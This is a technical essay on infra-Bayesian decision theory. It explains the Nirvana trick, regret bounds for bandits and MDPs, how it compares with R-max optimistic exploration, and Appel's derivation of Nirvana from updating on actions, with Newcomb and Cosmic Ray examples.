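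In some classes it can. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it is dealing with Omega. Under the Omega hypothesis, every round is Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega, and the best policy is to take one box every time. Under the anything-goes hypothesis, the opaque box may be full or empty in any round, regardless of the agent's plans, and the best policy is to take both boxes, which guarantees \$1,000 per round.

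The agent can do well under both hypotheses by taking one box until it finds the box empty and taking both boxes from then on. Against Omega it never finds the box empty, so it has no regret. Under the anything-goes hypothesis, the worst case is an empty first box, which costs the agent \$1,000 once. If utility 1 stands for \$1,001,000, its regret is then about $0.001\,(1-\gamma)$, which goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the class is learnable.

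By Proposition 12, the optimal policy for any prior that gives both hypotheses positive weight also learns the class. Even if the prior for Omega is one in a million, the optimal policy's regret on the Omega hypothesis is at most about $1{,}000\,(1-\gamma)$. This bound is 1 at $\gamma=0.999$, which is useless, but it falls to 0.001 at $\gamma=0.999999$.

An agent that follows the simple rule may never find out which hypothesis is true. If a stranger fills the box in every round for reasons of their own, the agent takes one box forever and misses an extra \$1,000 each time. It still gets far more than the anything-goes hypothesis guarantees, so the missed money doesn't count as regret.

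Other classes contain *traps*, mistakes that lose the agent a substantial share of its utility however patient it is. Suppose Omega predicts only the agent's first choice and uses that prediction to decide whether the opaque box will be full in all later rounds. Under one hypothesis, Omega rewards agents that start by taking one box, and under another, it rewards agents that start by taking both. The agent's first choice immediately reveals whether Omega's prediction was wrong, so the trick represents each hypothesis faithfully.

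But the agent has to choose before it has any evidence, as in the two worlds where a first move left or right settled every later reward, and its regret is close to 1 under one of the hypotheses. Nirvana can't help, since Murphy has guessed correctly and the problem lies in the class of hypotheses. The agent still has an optimal policy for any prior over the two hypotheses, but that policy is a bet on the more promising one, and Proposition 12 doesn't apply.

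### Explicit rates for sets of distributions

Learnability requires only that regret tend to zero, however slowly. The clearest rates are for *bandits*, problems named after slot machines, in which the agent pulls one of several "arms" in each round. The agent's choices never change which arms are available later, so there are no traps in which one wrong move makes every better option unavailable.

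In Kosoy's version, each arm has a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Murphy picks a distribution from the set each time the agent pulls the arm. The agent knows which assignments of credal sets to arms are possible, but not which one is true. Its regret after $N$ rounds is $N$ times the highest worst-case value of any arm, minus its expected total reward.

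For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, including the traffic lights, Kosoy's algorithm has regret $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ over $N$ rounds, so its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt N$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. After a million rounds, $\sqrt N$ is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. If there is also a positive gap, roughly a clear margin between the best option and the rest, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of $N$.

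Ordinary bandits have the same square-root rate. With $K$ arms and rewards between –1 and 1, a standard algorithm called UCB has regret of at most

$$8\sqrt{KN\ln N}+3K,$$

and for any algorithm there is some bandit on which its regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{KN}$. So for Kosoy's linear classes, replacing distributions with sets doesn't change how regret grows with the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors.

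A low regret bound has little practical use if the algorithm takes too long to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which a learner achieves $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ regret over $T$ rounds in polynomial time. In this case, arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a system of linear equations that connects the arm to the average outcome. Murphy may choose any outcome distribution whose average satisfies the equations. The rate can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, because the model includes ordinary linear bandits, for which regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable. The paper also shows that several small generalisations of the special case are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient general algorithm.

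They introduce their method with a simpler algorithm that has a slower rate. It pulls the same arm for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt n$. The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and enlarges the region whenever a block's average falls outside it. If the region then contains no outcome for some arm, the algorithm tries that arm. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the best worst case over the region.

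The algorithm can lose up to $n$ rounds of reward in a surprising block, but there are only about $\log n$ such blocks. In the other blocks, it loses about $1/\sqrt n$ per round because of the remaining noise. The total regret is $\tilde O(n+T/\sqrt n)$, and choosing $n=T^{2/3}$ gives $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives an average regret of 0.01 per round, compared with 0.001 for a $\sqrt T$ bound.

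The region may never grow to include everything that Murphy could do. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this is harmless, because the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that Murphy never uses. For the same reason, the agent that never discovers whether it is facing Omega still does well enough.

Appel and Kosoy studied more general classes in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure of difficulty introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). The learner guesses the true model and draws its decision from some distribution, while an opponent chooses the true model. The coefficient measures how much regret the opponent can cause without revealing that the guess is wrong. If it is small, in every round the learner either has low regret or gains useful information.

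In Appel and Kosoy's version, a model assigns a set of distributions to each decision. The opponent may also spread weight over several models, as long as their average squared distance from the learner's guess stays within a limit. A model at twice the permitted squared distance can therefore still receive half the weight and contribute half its regret, whereas a strict cut-off would exclude it.

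### Rates for worlds with predictors

These bandit models don't include Nirvana, and none of the rates above depends on it. One reason Kosoy and Pathak mention for studying learners smaller than their world is that someone else may be able to predict an agent's actions. But in their model, Murphy responds to the arm the learner has just pulled, so Murphy doesn't need to predict it.

A regret of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds corresponds roughly to a discounted regret of $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, since an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. If an agent could learn some class of predictor problems at that rate, with $\Delta=1$ and $p=0.01$, then at $\gamma=0.9999$ learning and wrong guesses would each add about 0.01 to the regret, ignoring constants. At $\gamma=0.999999$, learning would add 0.001 and wrong guesses only 0.0001. For a patient enough agent, the trick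 would account for a small part of the total regret.

Treating each complete policy for a round as an arm also gives an explicit rate for some predictor problems, without using Nirvana. Transparent Newcomb then has four arms. As long as Omega responds only to the agent's policy for the current round, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, and the ordinary UCB bound applies. After a million rounds, this bound limits the average regret to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method works even in the perfect full-box version, where the trick fails.

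The drawback is the number of arms. Suppose each round consists of five decisions, and before each one the agent makes a new observation with two possible values. The agent might have to act in 62 different situations, so with two actions there are $2^{62}$ policies, or about $4.6\times10^{18}$. The UCB bound is worthless until the number of rounds exceeds that. A set of ordinary environments preserves the individual steps within a round, so an agent could in principle use what it learns in one situation to evaluate every policy that might lead there. Gelb's theorem covers problems of this kind when they are pseudocausal, but it doesn't give the number of rounds a learner would need.

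## How does it differ from the imagined best state in optimistic exploration?

For ordinary environments, researchers have long had explicit bounds on how many steps a learner needs. One of the early proofs, in *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), relies on a fictitious state in the learning algorithm's model of the world that gives the highest possible reward forever. This state sounds like Nirvana, but its purpose is to make the agent try unfamiliar actions.

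### How R-max explores

R-max works in a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. If it always does what has worked best so far, it may keep pulling one lever that gives a reward of 0.5 and never discover that the other gives 0.9.

One approach, *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, is to assume the best about anything unfamiliar. Textbooks had presented this as a useful but ad hoc trick, and Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to justify it. In R-max, every state-action pair starts out as "unknown", and in the agent's model all unknown pairs lead to the fictitious state. After the agent has tried a pair $K$ times, it marks the pair as "known" and uses the observed frequencies instead. It always follows the best $T$-step plan for its current model, and replans whenever a pair becomes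 known.

With the two levers, the agent pulls the unfamiliar right lever because its model predicts a reward of 1 forever. After $K$ pulls, it has a good estimate of the lever's actual reward. It stays if the estimate is 0.9 and goes back to the left lever if it is 0.3.

The proof compares three average rewards over the next $T$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V^*$ be the best that any policy can achieve, $\tilde V$ what the agent's plan achieves in the model, and $V$ what it achieves in reality. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan leads to an unknown pair within those $T$ steps. Apart from small errors in the observed frequencies, the model never gives a policy less than its real value, so $\tilde V\ge V^*$. The model and reality differ only if the agent reaches an unknown pair, so $V\ge\tilde V-p$. Therefore

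$$V\;\ge\;V^*-p.$$

If $p$ is below 0.05, the agent's average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. Otherwise, it has at least a 5% chance of trying an unknown pair and learning something. The agent doesn't need to know which case applies.

The agent also can't keep trying unknown pairs forever. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 pairs, so if $K$ is 50, it can try unknown pairs at most $40\times 50=2{,}000$ times. Each block of $T$ steps in which it falls more than 0.05 short has at least a 5% chance of including one of those tries. The expected number of such blocks is therefore at most $2{,}000/0.05=40{,}000$, however long the agent runs.

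A $K$ of 50 is far too small for the theorem, which requires at least $(4NT/\varepsilon)^3$ trials per pair for $N$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$. With 10 states, $T=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 64 billion trials per pair. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubted that such a guarantee would be useful in large practical problems.

### The Garden of Eden

*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) calls its imaginary state the "Garden of Eden" and describes it as identical to the one in R-max. The two methods differ in how the agent stops believing in that state. In Szita and Lőrincz's method, the agent starts as if every action in every state had already led to the Garden of Eden once. After $n$ real tries of an action in a given state, its model gives that action a $1/(n+1)$ probability of leading there, which is 10% after nine tries and 2% after 49. The agent can therefore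 use the transitions it observes from the first try onwards, whereas R-max ignores them until the $K$th.

This made a large difference in one of their tests, in which an agent chooses among six slot machines with winning probabilities between 0.01 and 1. Their algorithm collected about 10.0 million in reward over 5,000 steps, compared with a published 2.8 million for R-max. In another test, where the agent has to swim upstream, the totals were much closer, at 3.2 and 3.0 million.

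Because the probability of the Garden of Eden falls quickly, Szita and Lőrincz's theorem requires an enormous reward there. With a smaller one, a few unlucky tries could make the agent permanently abandon a good action. For 10 states, 4 actions, real rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem sets the imaginary reward at about 3.8 million per step. (This is for a 95% chance of the guarantee holding, with an error of 0.1 in a discounted total that can reach 10.) A finite Nirvana has a similar weakness, since its reward may be too small to make up for a low chance of contradicting Murphy. But the reward set by the theorem is very conservative. In the river test, Szita and Lőrincz used an imaginary reward of 2,000, although the best real reward was 10,000.

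### Counting mistakes or adding up losses

R-max has a *sample-complexity* guarantee, which limits how long the agent takes to become nearly optimal. Someone has to choose the acceptable error $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the agent may keep losing that much at every step. A regret bound also includes these small losses.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of guarantee. R-max needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps to bring its average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $T$ is now the number of steps in the agent's whole run, the smallest $\varepsilon$ it can guarantee is therefore about $T^{-1/3}$, which allows a total loss of about $T^{2/3}$. They consider even this bound too favourable to R-max, because the number of steps it needs also depends on how long the best policy takes to reach its average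 reward.

Their own algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic without an imaginary state. It keeps a set of all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given the observations so far, picks the one that offers the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. As data accumulate, the set shrinks and there is less room for optimism. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret after $T$ steps is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

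$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}.$$

Here $D$ is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the quickest route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is smaller than $T$ only after about a billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

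Later work has closed most of this gap. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) replaces the diameter with the *span*, the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward under the best policy. The span is never larger than the diameter. A 2024 algorithm by Boone and Zhang had already achieved the optimal rate, $\sqrt{\text{span}\times SAT}$ up to logarithms, without knowing the span in advance. But its guarantee reaches that rate only after about $\text{span}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, or $10^{62}$ for 10 states, 4 actions and a span of 10. Zamir and colleagues reduce this to $\text{span}^2S^3A$, or 400,000 in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm is still optimistic, since it adds to each action's estimated value a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience.

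The diameter has to be finite because optimism doesn't protect an agent from traps. An optimistic agent tries unfamiliar actions even when one of them might ruin it. An agent that falls into a trap can still meet Szita and Lőrincz's guarantee, because the guarantee compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current state. In the two worlds where the first move determines every later reward, an agent that makes the wrong move counts as optimal from the second step onwards. Kosoy and Appel use a definition of regret that compares whole policies from the beginning, and by that definition the same agent has a regret of 1.

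### R-max against a real opponent

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for games as well as MDPs. In a game, the next state and the reward also depend on an adversary's action, and the agent uses maximin, so R-max combines worst-case planning with an imaginary best outcome, as the Nirvana trick does.

Suppose the agent and the adversary play the same game over and over. The agent has seen three of the four possible outcomes:

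| Agent's action | Adversary plays left | Adversary plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Down | 0.5 | not yet seen (really 0.2) |

The agent assumes the missing entry is 1, so "down" looks better than "up" whatever the adversary does. As long as the adversary plays left, the agent gets 0.5 per round. This is more than the average of 0.44 it could guarantee by playing up 60% of the time and down 40% if it knew all four entries. If the adversary plays right, the agent gets only 0.2 that round, but it learns the missing entry and can guarantee an average of 0.44 from then on.

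So the adversary can prevent the agent from learning only by giving it at least as much reward as it could have guaranteed with full knowledge. Murphy has a similar choice. A correct guess gives the agent the reward it would get from the real predictor, while a wrong guess could send the agent to Nirvana.

But the adversary in R-max is a real player, and the agent has to see its actions to fill in the table. When the adversary plays right, the agent loses some reward and gains information. The limit of 2,000 tries applies to events that actually happen to the agent. Murphy's wrong guesses exist only in the agent's calculation, so the limit of about $1/p$ harmful guesses in the regret calculation applies to events in a hypothetical world.

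### What Nirvana does instead

In an MDP, the R-max agent plans to reach the imaginary state, but every time it tries an unknown state-action pair, it reaches a real state instead. An agent with a correctly written hypothesis and an infinite Nirvana reward avoids this mismatch because it never counts on reaching Nirvana. The two models therefore err in opposite directions. The value of the R-max agent's plan in its model is at least as high as the best real value, whereas the worst-case value of a policy under the Nirvana hypothesis is at most its real value.

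An action's familiarity doesn't affect whether it leads to Nirvana. In the Newcomb environment with "both boxes" hard-coded, taking one box leads to Nirvana even if the agent has done so a thousand times before. An action the agent has never tried doesn't lead to Nirvana if the hard-coded policy prescribes it.

Optimistic exploration doesn't solve the problem that Nirvana was designed for, either. Suppose an R-max agent faces counterfactual mugging in every round, with the original fair coin and \$1,000,000 prize, and treats heads and tails as two states. After enough trials, it knows that on heads, paying costs \$100 and refusing costs nothing, and that the next toss is fair whichever it chooses. So it refuses from then on, Omega stops awarding the prize on tails, and the agent earns nothing instead of the average of \$499,950 per round it would earn by paying. More exploration wouldn't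 help, because the prize depends on the agent's policy and the R-max model can't represent that dependence.

The two devices also respond differently to data. Once all 40 pairs in the example are known, no action in the R-max model leads to the imaginary state. The Nirvana rule has to stay, because if an agent dropped it even after a million rounds of Newcomb's problem, Murphy could guess "both boxes" without risk, and the agent would start taking both. Observations can still be evidence against the whole hypothesis, as when an agent takes one box and finds it empty.

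### Swapping the best case and the worst case

Optimism works in R-max because the agent can test its high estimates by trying the actions. An agent that has to learn from a fixed set of past data can't do this, so an action that looks good only because nobody has tried it may continue to look good. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm for this situation that, in contrast to R-max, lowers the estimated value of an action by a penalty that is larger the fewer times the action appears in the data. The same penalty would harm an agent that can experiment. If it valued the untried right lever at 0, it would pull the left one forever and miss out on 0.4 per pull.

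The Nirvana trick fails if the agent plans for the best case. In Newcomb's problem, each policy contradicts one of the two hard-coded guesses, so both policies have an infinite reward as their best case and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If a wrong guess led to an imaginary hell instead of Nirvana, the best case would be a correct guess, and the agent would take one box.

This reversed version also handles the transparent problem in which a perfect Omega predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. An agent that would take only the full box has a best case of \$100, which is what Omega actually pays it, while an agent that would take both boxes whatever it sees has a best case of \$1.

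It fails in Gelb's other version, where Omega leaves the second box empty only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Suppose the agent would take both boxes whether the second was empty or full. Its best case is an environment where Omega wrongly guesses that the agent would leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing the second box empty. Omega then fills the second box, the agent takes both, and nothing contradicts the guess. The agent expects \$1,001,000, the same as if it really would leave the \$1,000 behind, so it has no reason to change its policy. But the real Omega leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets \$1,000.

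## Is Nirvana an arbitrary addition?

Neither Nirvana nor the imaginary hell of the reversed trick ever happens, so one may wonder why the theory needs them. In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, one critic pointed out that Kosoy and Appel give the unwanted cases infinite value only so that the minimum will skip them, and asked why they don't just cross those cases out. The critic suspected that the agent takes one box only because someone quietly built that answer into the problem.

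For Newcomb's table, the critic is right about the arithmetic. If we delete the two infinite entries, each row has one entry left, and the agent still compares \$1,000,000 with \$1,000. Deleting Nirvana changes nothing in any problem in the infinite version, because Murphy never picks an environment that gives the agent a chance of Nirvana. With a reward of 1, Murphy sometimes picks such an environment, so deleting Nirvana can change a policy's value. Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't need Nirvana, since probability can disappear instead, as it does in Gelb's models.

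### What crossing out does to a hypothesis

The critic's proposal deletes combinations of a policy and an environment, and can't delete whole environments. If the environment where the agent is predicted to take both boxes were deleted, and there were no Nirvana, the agent would take both boxes, because that pays \$1,001,000 instead of \$1,000,000 in the remaining environment. Both environments therefore have to stay, and the agent's policy determines which of them Murphy may use, so the result is a belief function.

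In counterfactual mugging, for example, the crossing out leaves Murphy with one option against each policy:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Theta(\text{pay})&=\{\tfrac12\ \text{heads, pays \$100};\ \ \tfrac12\ \text{tails, wins \$1,000,000}\}\\
\Theta(\text{refuse})&=\{\tfrac12\ \text{heads, pays nothing};\ \ \tfrac12\ \text{tails, wins nothing}\}
\end{aligned}$$

No ordinary environment produces both, so a planning method that needs ordinary environments can't use this belief function.

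We also have to decide whether the unwanted cases are all the combinations in which the hard-coded policy differs from the agent's, or only those in which the agent has some chance of exposing the difference. The two rules give different results in the perfect version of transparent Newcomb, where an agent that follows one/both (one box if it is full, both if it is empty) can't expose the wrong guess both/both. Deleting every mismatch removes this case, so the agent correctly values its policy at \$100. Deleting only the mismatches that the agent could expose keeps this case, so the agent values its policy at \$1, as it does with Nirvana.

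The agent fails in transparent Newcomb because an ordinary environment can check a guess only against what the agent actually does. The critic took this failure as further evidence that the trick only returns what someone put into it. But the description of Omega put into the trick is correct, and it implies that one/both earns \$100. If the trick only returned this, the agent would get the right answer.

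### Putting Nirvana back

Kosoy and Appel proved that a fixed procedure can convert a belief function into a set of environments, and back. They call a belief function *causal* if each of Murphy's options against one policy comes from an environment that also supplies an option against every other policy. If a causal belief function, with or without Nirvana, meets some basic conditions, one can recover a set of environments that generates it. The recovered set may include extra environments that, for each policy, behave like some other member of the set.

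The belief function for counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not causal. Kosoy and Appel make it causal with a *Nirvana injection*. The injection uses *partial policies*, which are plans that leave the agent's action open in some situations. Let $\sigma$ be the partial policy that leaves open what to do on heads. Murphy has the same options against $\sigma$ as against "pay" and "refuse", except that histories stop when the coin lands heads.

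Now extend $\sigma$ to a complete policy $\pi$. If a history $h$ has no open point left, it stays as it is. If it stopped at an open point, it continues with the action that $\pi$ prescribes, and then Nirvana:

$$I(h)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } h \text{ is complete under } \pi,\\[2pt] h\,\pi(h)\,\text{Nirvana} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The injection adds the extended distributions to Murphy's options against $\pi$. In the mugging, this gives each complete policy two new options, which appear in the table next to the original ones:

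| Agent's policy | Original option | Added by the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | pays on heads, prize on tails | Nirvana on heads, prize on tails |
| | | Nirvana on heads, nothing on tails |
| Refuse | nothing on heads, nothing on tails | Nirvana on heads, prize on tails |
| | | Nirvana on heads, nothing on tails |

An ordinary environment can now supply one option for each policy. One such environment awards no prize on tails, and on heads it sends the agent to Nirvana if it pays but not if it refuses. This is exactly the environment with "refuse" hard-coded. The environment with "pay" hard-coded arises in the same way. The injection also produces extra environments, such as one in which either action on heads leads to Nirvana, but Murphy never uses them.

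The general procedure does this for every partial policy that $\pi$ extends, and then adds mixtures and limits. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 3.1 proves that it turns every pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that deleting all options with a chance of Nirvana then gives back exactly the original. Deleting those options from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one. (They state the theorem for plans of finite length, and another theorem extends it to complete policies.)

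If we take a causal hypothesis, remove Nirvana and put it back, we may end up with different Nirvana options from the original ones, but this can't affect a decision. Kosoy and Appel also prove that two hypotheses give every policy the same worst-case value, for every utility function, exactly when they are identical apart from Nirvana. They remark that the translation would be exact in both directions if Nirvana were worth 1 at every step forever.

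The theorem needs the pseudocausal condition. In the perfect version of transparent Newcomb, a partial policy can specify taking both boxes if the second is empty and leave open what to do if it is full. One of Murphy's options against this policy is "empty, takes both, \$1". This option never reaches the open point, so the injection copies it unchanged into the set for one/both. It contains no Nirvana, so deleting Nirvana afterwards doesn't remove it, and Murphy has gained an option that wasn't in the original hypothesis.

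Theorem 3.2 uses surmeasures to cover acausal hypotheses like this one. Its version of the injection also marks Nirvana after a full box as possible, with the infinitesimal probability $0^+$. Deleting everything that makes Nirvana possible then removes the extra \$1 option and recovers the original hypothesis.

So the critic is right that one can remove Nirvana without changing any decision, but adding it does restore the set of environments, as Kosoy and Appel say. They present the choice as a matter of philosophical taste. Someone who thinks Nirvana is an ugly hack can work with belief functions instead, while keeping Nirvana lets every hypothesis be a set of environments.

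### Kosoy's reply to the critic

Kosoy thought the critic had missed a more central point about learning. In many repeated games like Newcomb's problem, a classical reinforcement learner doesn't find the best policy, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent does if the game is pseudocausal. She acknowledged that this is a standard for agents, not an algorithm that meets it. Her reply defends infra-Bayesianism well, but it doesn't support Nirvana in particular, because agents in Gelb's models meet the same standard without Nirvana.

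Kosoy was also inclined to think that agents shouldn't have to succeed in transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega. To succeed, an agent would have to stick to its plan even after observing something its hypothesis had ruled out completely. A learning agent should instead drop that hypothesis and rely on its others. She therefore wanted pseudocausality to be part of what makes a decision problem fair. Some standard of fairness is necessary, because one can invent a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that doesn't make choosing alphabetically rational.

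The critic thought learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem rules this out, but she didn't offer a proof. She also corrected herself, saying that in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a further development of the theory, an agent that repeatedly faces this version of transparent Newcomb would take one box, so pseudocausality isn't quite the right standard there.

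### Hypotheses that include the agent's own action

In 2021 Appel gave a different answer to the charge that Nirvana is a hack. On this account, nobody has to add Nirvana, because it appears when an agent works out from a description of the whole world what each of its actions would lead to.

A *third-person* hypothesis takes no input and describes the world from outside, with the agent's action as one of the events in it. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as an input and describes what follows. Environments and belief functions are first-person.

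An agent needs a first-person hypothesis to compare its options. The obvious way to get one from a third-person hypothesis is to update on "I take this action" for each action separately.

Newcomb's problem has a simple third-person description, a set of two distributions. In world A, it is certain that the box is full and the agent takes one box. In world B, it is certain that the box is empty and the agent takes both. If utility 1 stands for \$1,001,000, A is worth 0.999 and B is worth 0.001. The set doesn't assign probabilities to A and B, so it leaves the agent's choice open.

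An infra-Bayesian update turns the outcomes that don't fit the observation into a constant, so the agent needs a value for them. After a coin toss, it uses its real utility. Appel argues that actions are different, since an agent that decides on one action no longer cares what would have followed from another. The outcomes that don't fit should then all get the same value, and Appel chooses 1. If $M$ is the set of distributions, the value of action $a$ is

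$$V(a)=\min_{\mu\in M}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathbf 1_a U]+\mu(\text{not } a)\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf 1_a$ is 1 if the agent takes action $a$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu(\text{not } a)$ is the probability that it takes some other action.

Suppose the agent considers taking one box. World A fits this completely, so its value is still 0.999. World B doesn't fit at all. None of its real utility remains, and its whole probability counts as utility 1. If the agent considers taking both boxes, A and B swap roles:

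| Action | World A | World B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Both boxes | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

This is the Nirvana table with 1 in place of infinity, and the agent takes one box. The description of the two worlds contained no imaginary reward. The 1s appeared because the agent updated on an action that one of the worlds rules out.

If *every* distribution rules out an action, that action has the highest possible value overall. Without world B, for example, taking both boxes is worth 1 and the agent prefers it. The same thing happened when someone left an environment out of the hand-written Newcomb hypothesis.

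### Why a contradiction is worth the maximum

Appel explains the value of 1 by considering contradictory information. Combining two pieces of information means intersecting two sets. The more an agent knows, the fewer members its set has, and removing members never lowers the worst case. Contradictory information leaves the set empty. An empty set satisfies every guarantee because it has no member with utility below the guaranteed amount.

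By the usual convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity, which gives the infinite version of Nirvana. If utilities can't exceed 1, the contradiction becomes an object with no probability and a constant of 1, so its value is 1. Appel also proves that updating with the value 1 is the same as keeping the outcomes that fit the observation and replacing the rest with a contradiction.

The same rule appears when Appel describes the world one step at a time. In one such model, the hidden state consists of a policy and a complete future history, which Appel calls a destiny. If the agent takes the next action in the destiny, the world moves on by one step. Any other action leads to a contradiction. This is almost the rule that Kosoy and Appel had written by hand for hard-coded policies.

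Appel connects the Nirvana trick to *modal decision theory*, in which an agent chooses by looking for proofs about what would follow from its actions. Suppose such an agent proves that it won't take some action. Any statement of the form "if I take this action, my utility will be at least $u$" is then true, whatever $u$ is, because the "if" part is false. The action seems to guarantee the maximum utility, so the agent takes it. Appel considers modal decision theory a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework.

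A related theory uses *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Its agents take random actions with a small probability, so they can estimate what would follow from each action. Here too, an agent that is nearly certain not to take an action sometimes takes it.

### The Cosmic Ray Problem

These theories make agents act against their own predictions to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies like the one in the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent can go left, for a utility of 0.4, or right, for 0.5. A shower of cosmic rays might flip its choice and corrupt its later decisions, in which case its utility is 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left. If it goes right, cosmic rays are almost certainly the cause. An evidential reasoner therefore goes left, which confirms its prediction.

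Appel works out what an infra-Bayesian agent would do under three different hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 99.9% left, 0.1% right because of cosmic rays | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left, or certainly right because of cosmic rays | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: the agent intends left or intends right, and cosmic rays flip its choice 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

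Under the first hypothesis, going left is worth $0.999\times 0.4+0.001=0.4006$. Going right is worth $0.001\times 0+0.999=0.999$, since the agent almost certainly won't do it. The agent goes right and escapes the prophecy, but for a bad reason. The 0.999 comes from the contradiction, so the agent would go right even if doing so really did summon the cosmic rays.

The effect isn't limited to very unlikely actions. With a single distribution in which going right always involves cosmic rays, the agent goes right whenever the probability that it will is below 37.5%. Appel points out how dangerous this could be. Suppose not launching nuclear weapons has utility 0.9, launching them has utility 0, and an agent is 99.9% sure that it won't launch them. It values restraint at about 0.900 and a launch at 0.999, so it launches.

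We can fix this by leaving the agent's action open, with a distribution for each action it might take. If one distribution has the agent certainly launching, the worst case for launching falls to 0. An action looks better than it is only if *every* distribution makes it improbable.

The other two hypotheses in the table follow this advice. If going right causes cosmic rays, the agent goes left. If cosmic rays are a rare accident whichever way the agent intends to go, it goes right. Appel concludes that the problem disappears, but someone still has to write a hypothesis that leaves the choice open and describes the cosmic rays correctly.

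Appel also gives a reason for not assigning probabilities to the agent's own action. The agent can read any prediction its reasoning produces, compute further, and then act differently. For the purposes of prediction, the agent is therefore an adversary with extra computing power, and maximin is designed for this kind of uncertainty.

With unbounded utilities, the third hypothesis fails. The update then discards every distribution that gives the other action any probability. Every distribution gives both actions some probability, so the update discards them all and both actions have infinite value. The agent can avoid this by updating on what it intends to do instead of on what it does. Intending left is then worth 0.3996 and intending right is worth 0.4995, whether utilities are bounded or unbounded.

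### How much the derivation assumes

Appel later wrote that Nirvana had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out" of the mathematics in its most elegant form. But how far it follows depends on the update rule, which has to give some value to the outcomes that an action rules out. In Newcomb's problem, three possible choices lead to different results:

| Value of the outcomes that the action rules out | One box | Both boxes |
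|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's real utility | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only a value of 1 for Nirvana gives the agent a reason to prefer one action over another. If the value is 0, Murphy can always pick the world that the action rules out, so every action is worth 0. If the real utility is used instead, updating on an action changes nothing, so all actions again have the same value.

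Appel's own argument against 0 uses an event that has a probability of 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under another. Suppose the utility is 0.5 if the event happens. If the utility is set to 0 when the event doesn't happen, the two distributions have values of 0.1 and 0.4, so the worst case comes from the distribution that gave the event a probability of 0.2. If it is set to 1 instead, the values are 0.9 and 0.6, and the worst case comes from the other distribution. It makes more sense for an agent to rely on that one, since it predicted the event better.

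Ordinary conditioning needs no imaginary value. The agent rescales each distribution to fit the action and drops any distribution that rules the action out. This also leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But in the Cosmic Ray Problem, when the agent may intend either direction, ordinary conditioning makes both actions worth 0. Whichever way the agent goes, one distribution attributes the move entirely to cosmic rays, and rescaling turns a probability of 0.1% into certainty. The value 1 prevents this, so there is a reason to use it besides recovering the Nirvana trick, though that reason assumes worst-case planning.

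The result also depends on what the third-person hypothesis includes. If it includes only what happens, the possible histories for transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega are "full, takes one, \$100", "empty, takes one, \$0" and "empty, takes both, \$1". An agent that considers the policy one/both updates on its actions fitting that policy. This rules out only the \$0 history, so the worst case is \$1, as with the ordinary Nirvana trick. If each history is also labelled with the policy that produced it, the agent can update on "my policy is one/both". This leaves only the \$100 history, so the agent values the policy correctly. The update rule is the same in both cases, so whoever writes the hypothesis still has to decide whether the agent's policy is a fact about the world in addition to what the agent does.

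## Does the trick describe anything a real agent does?

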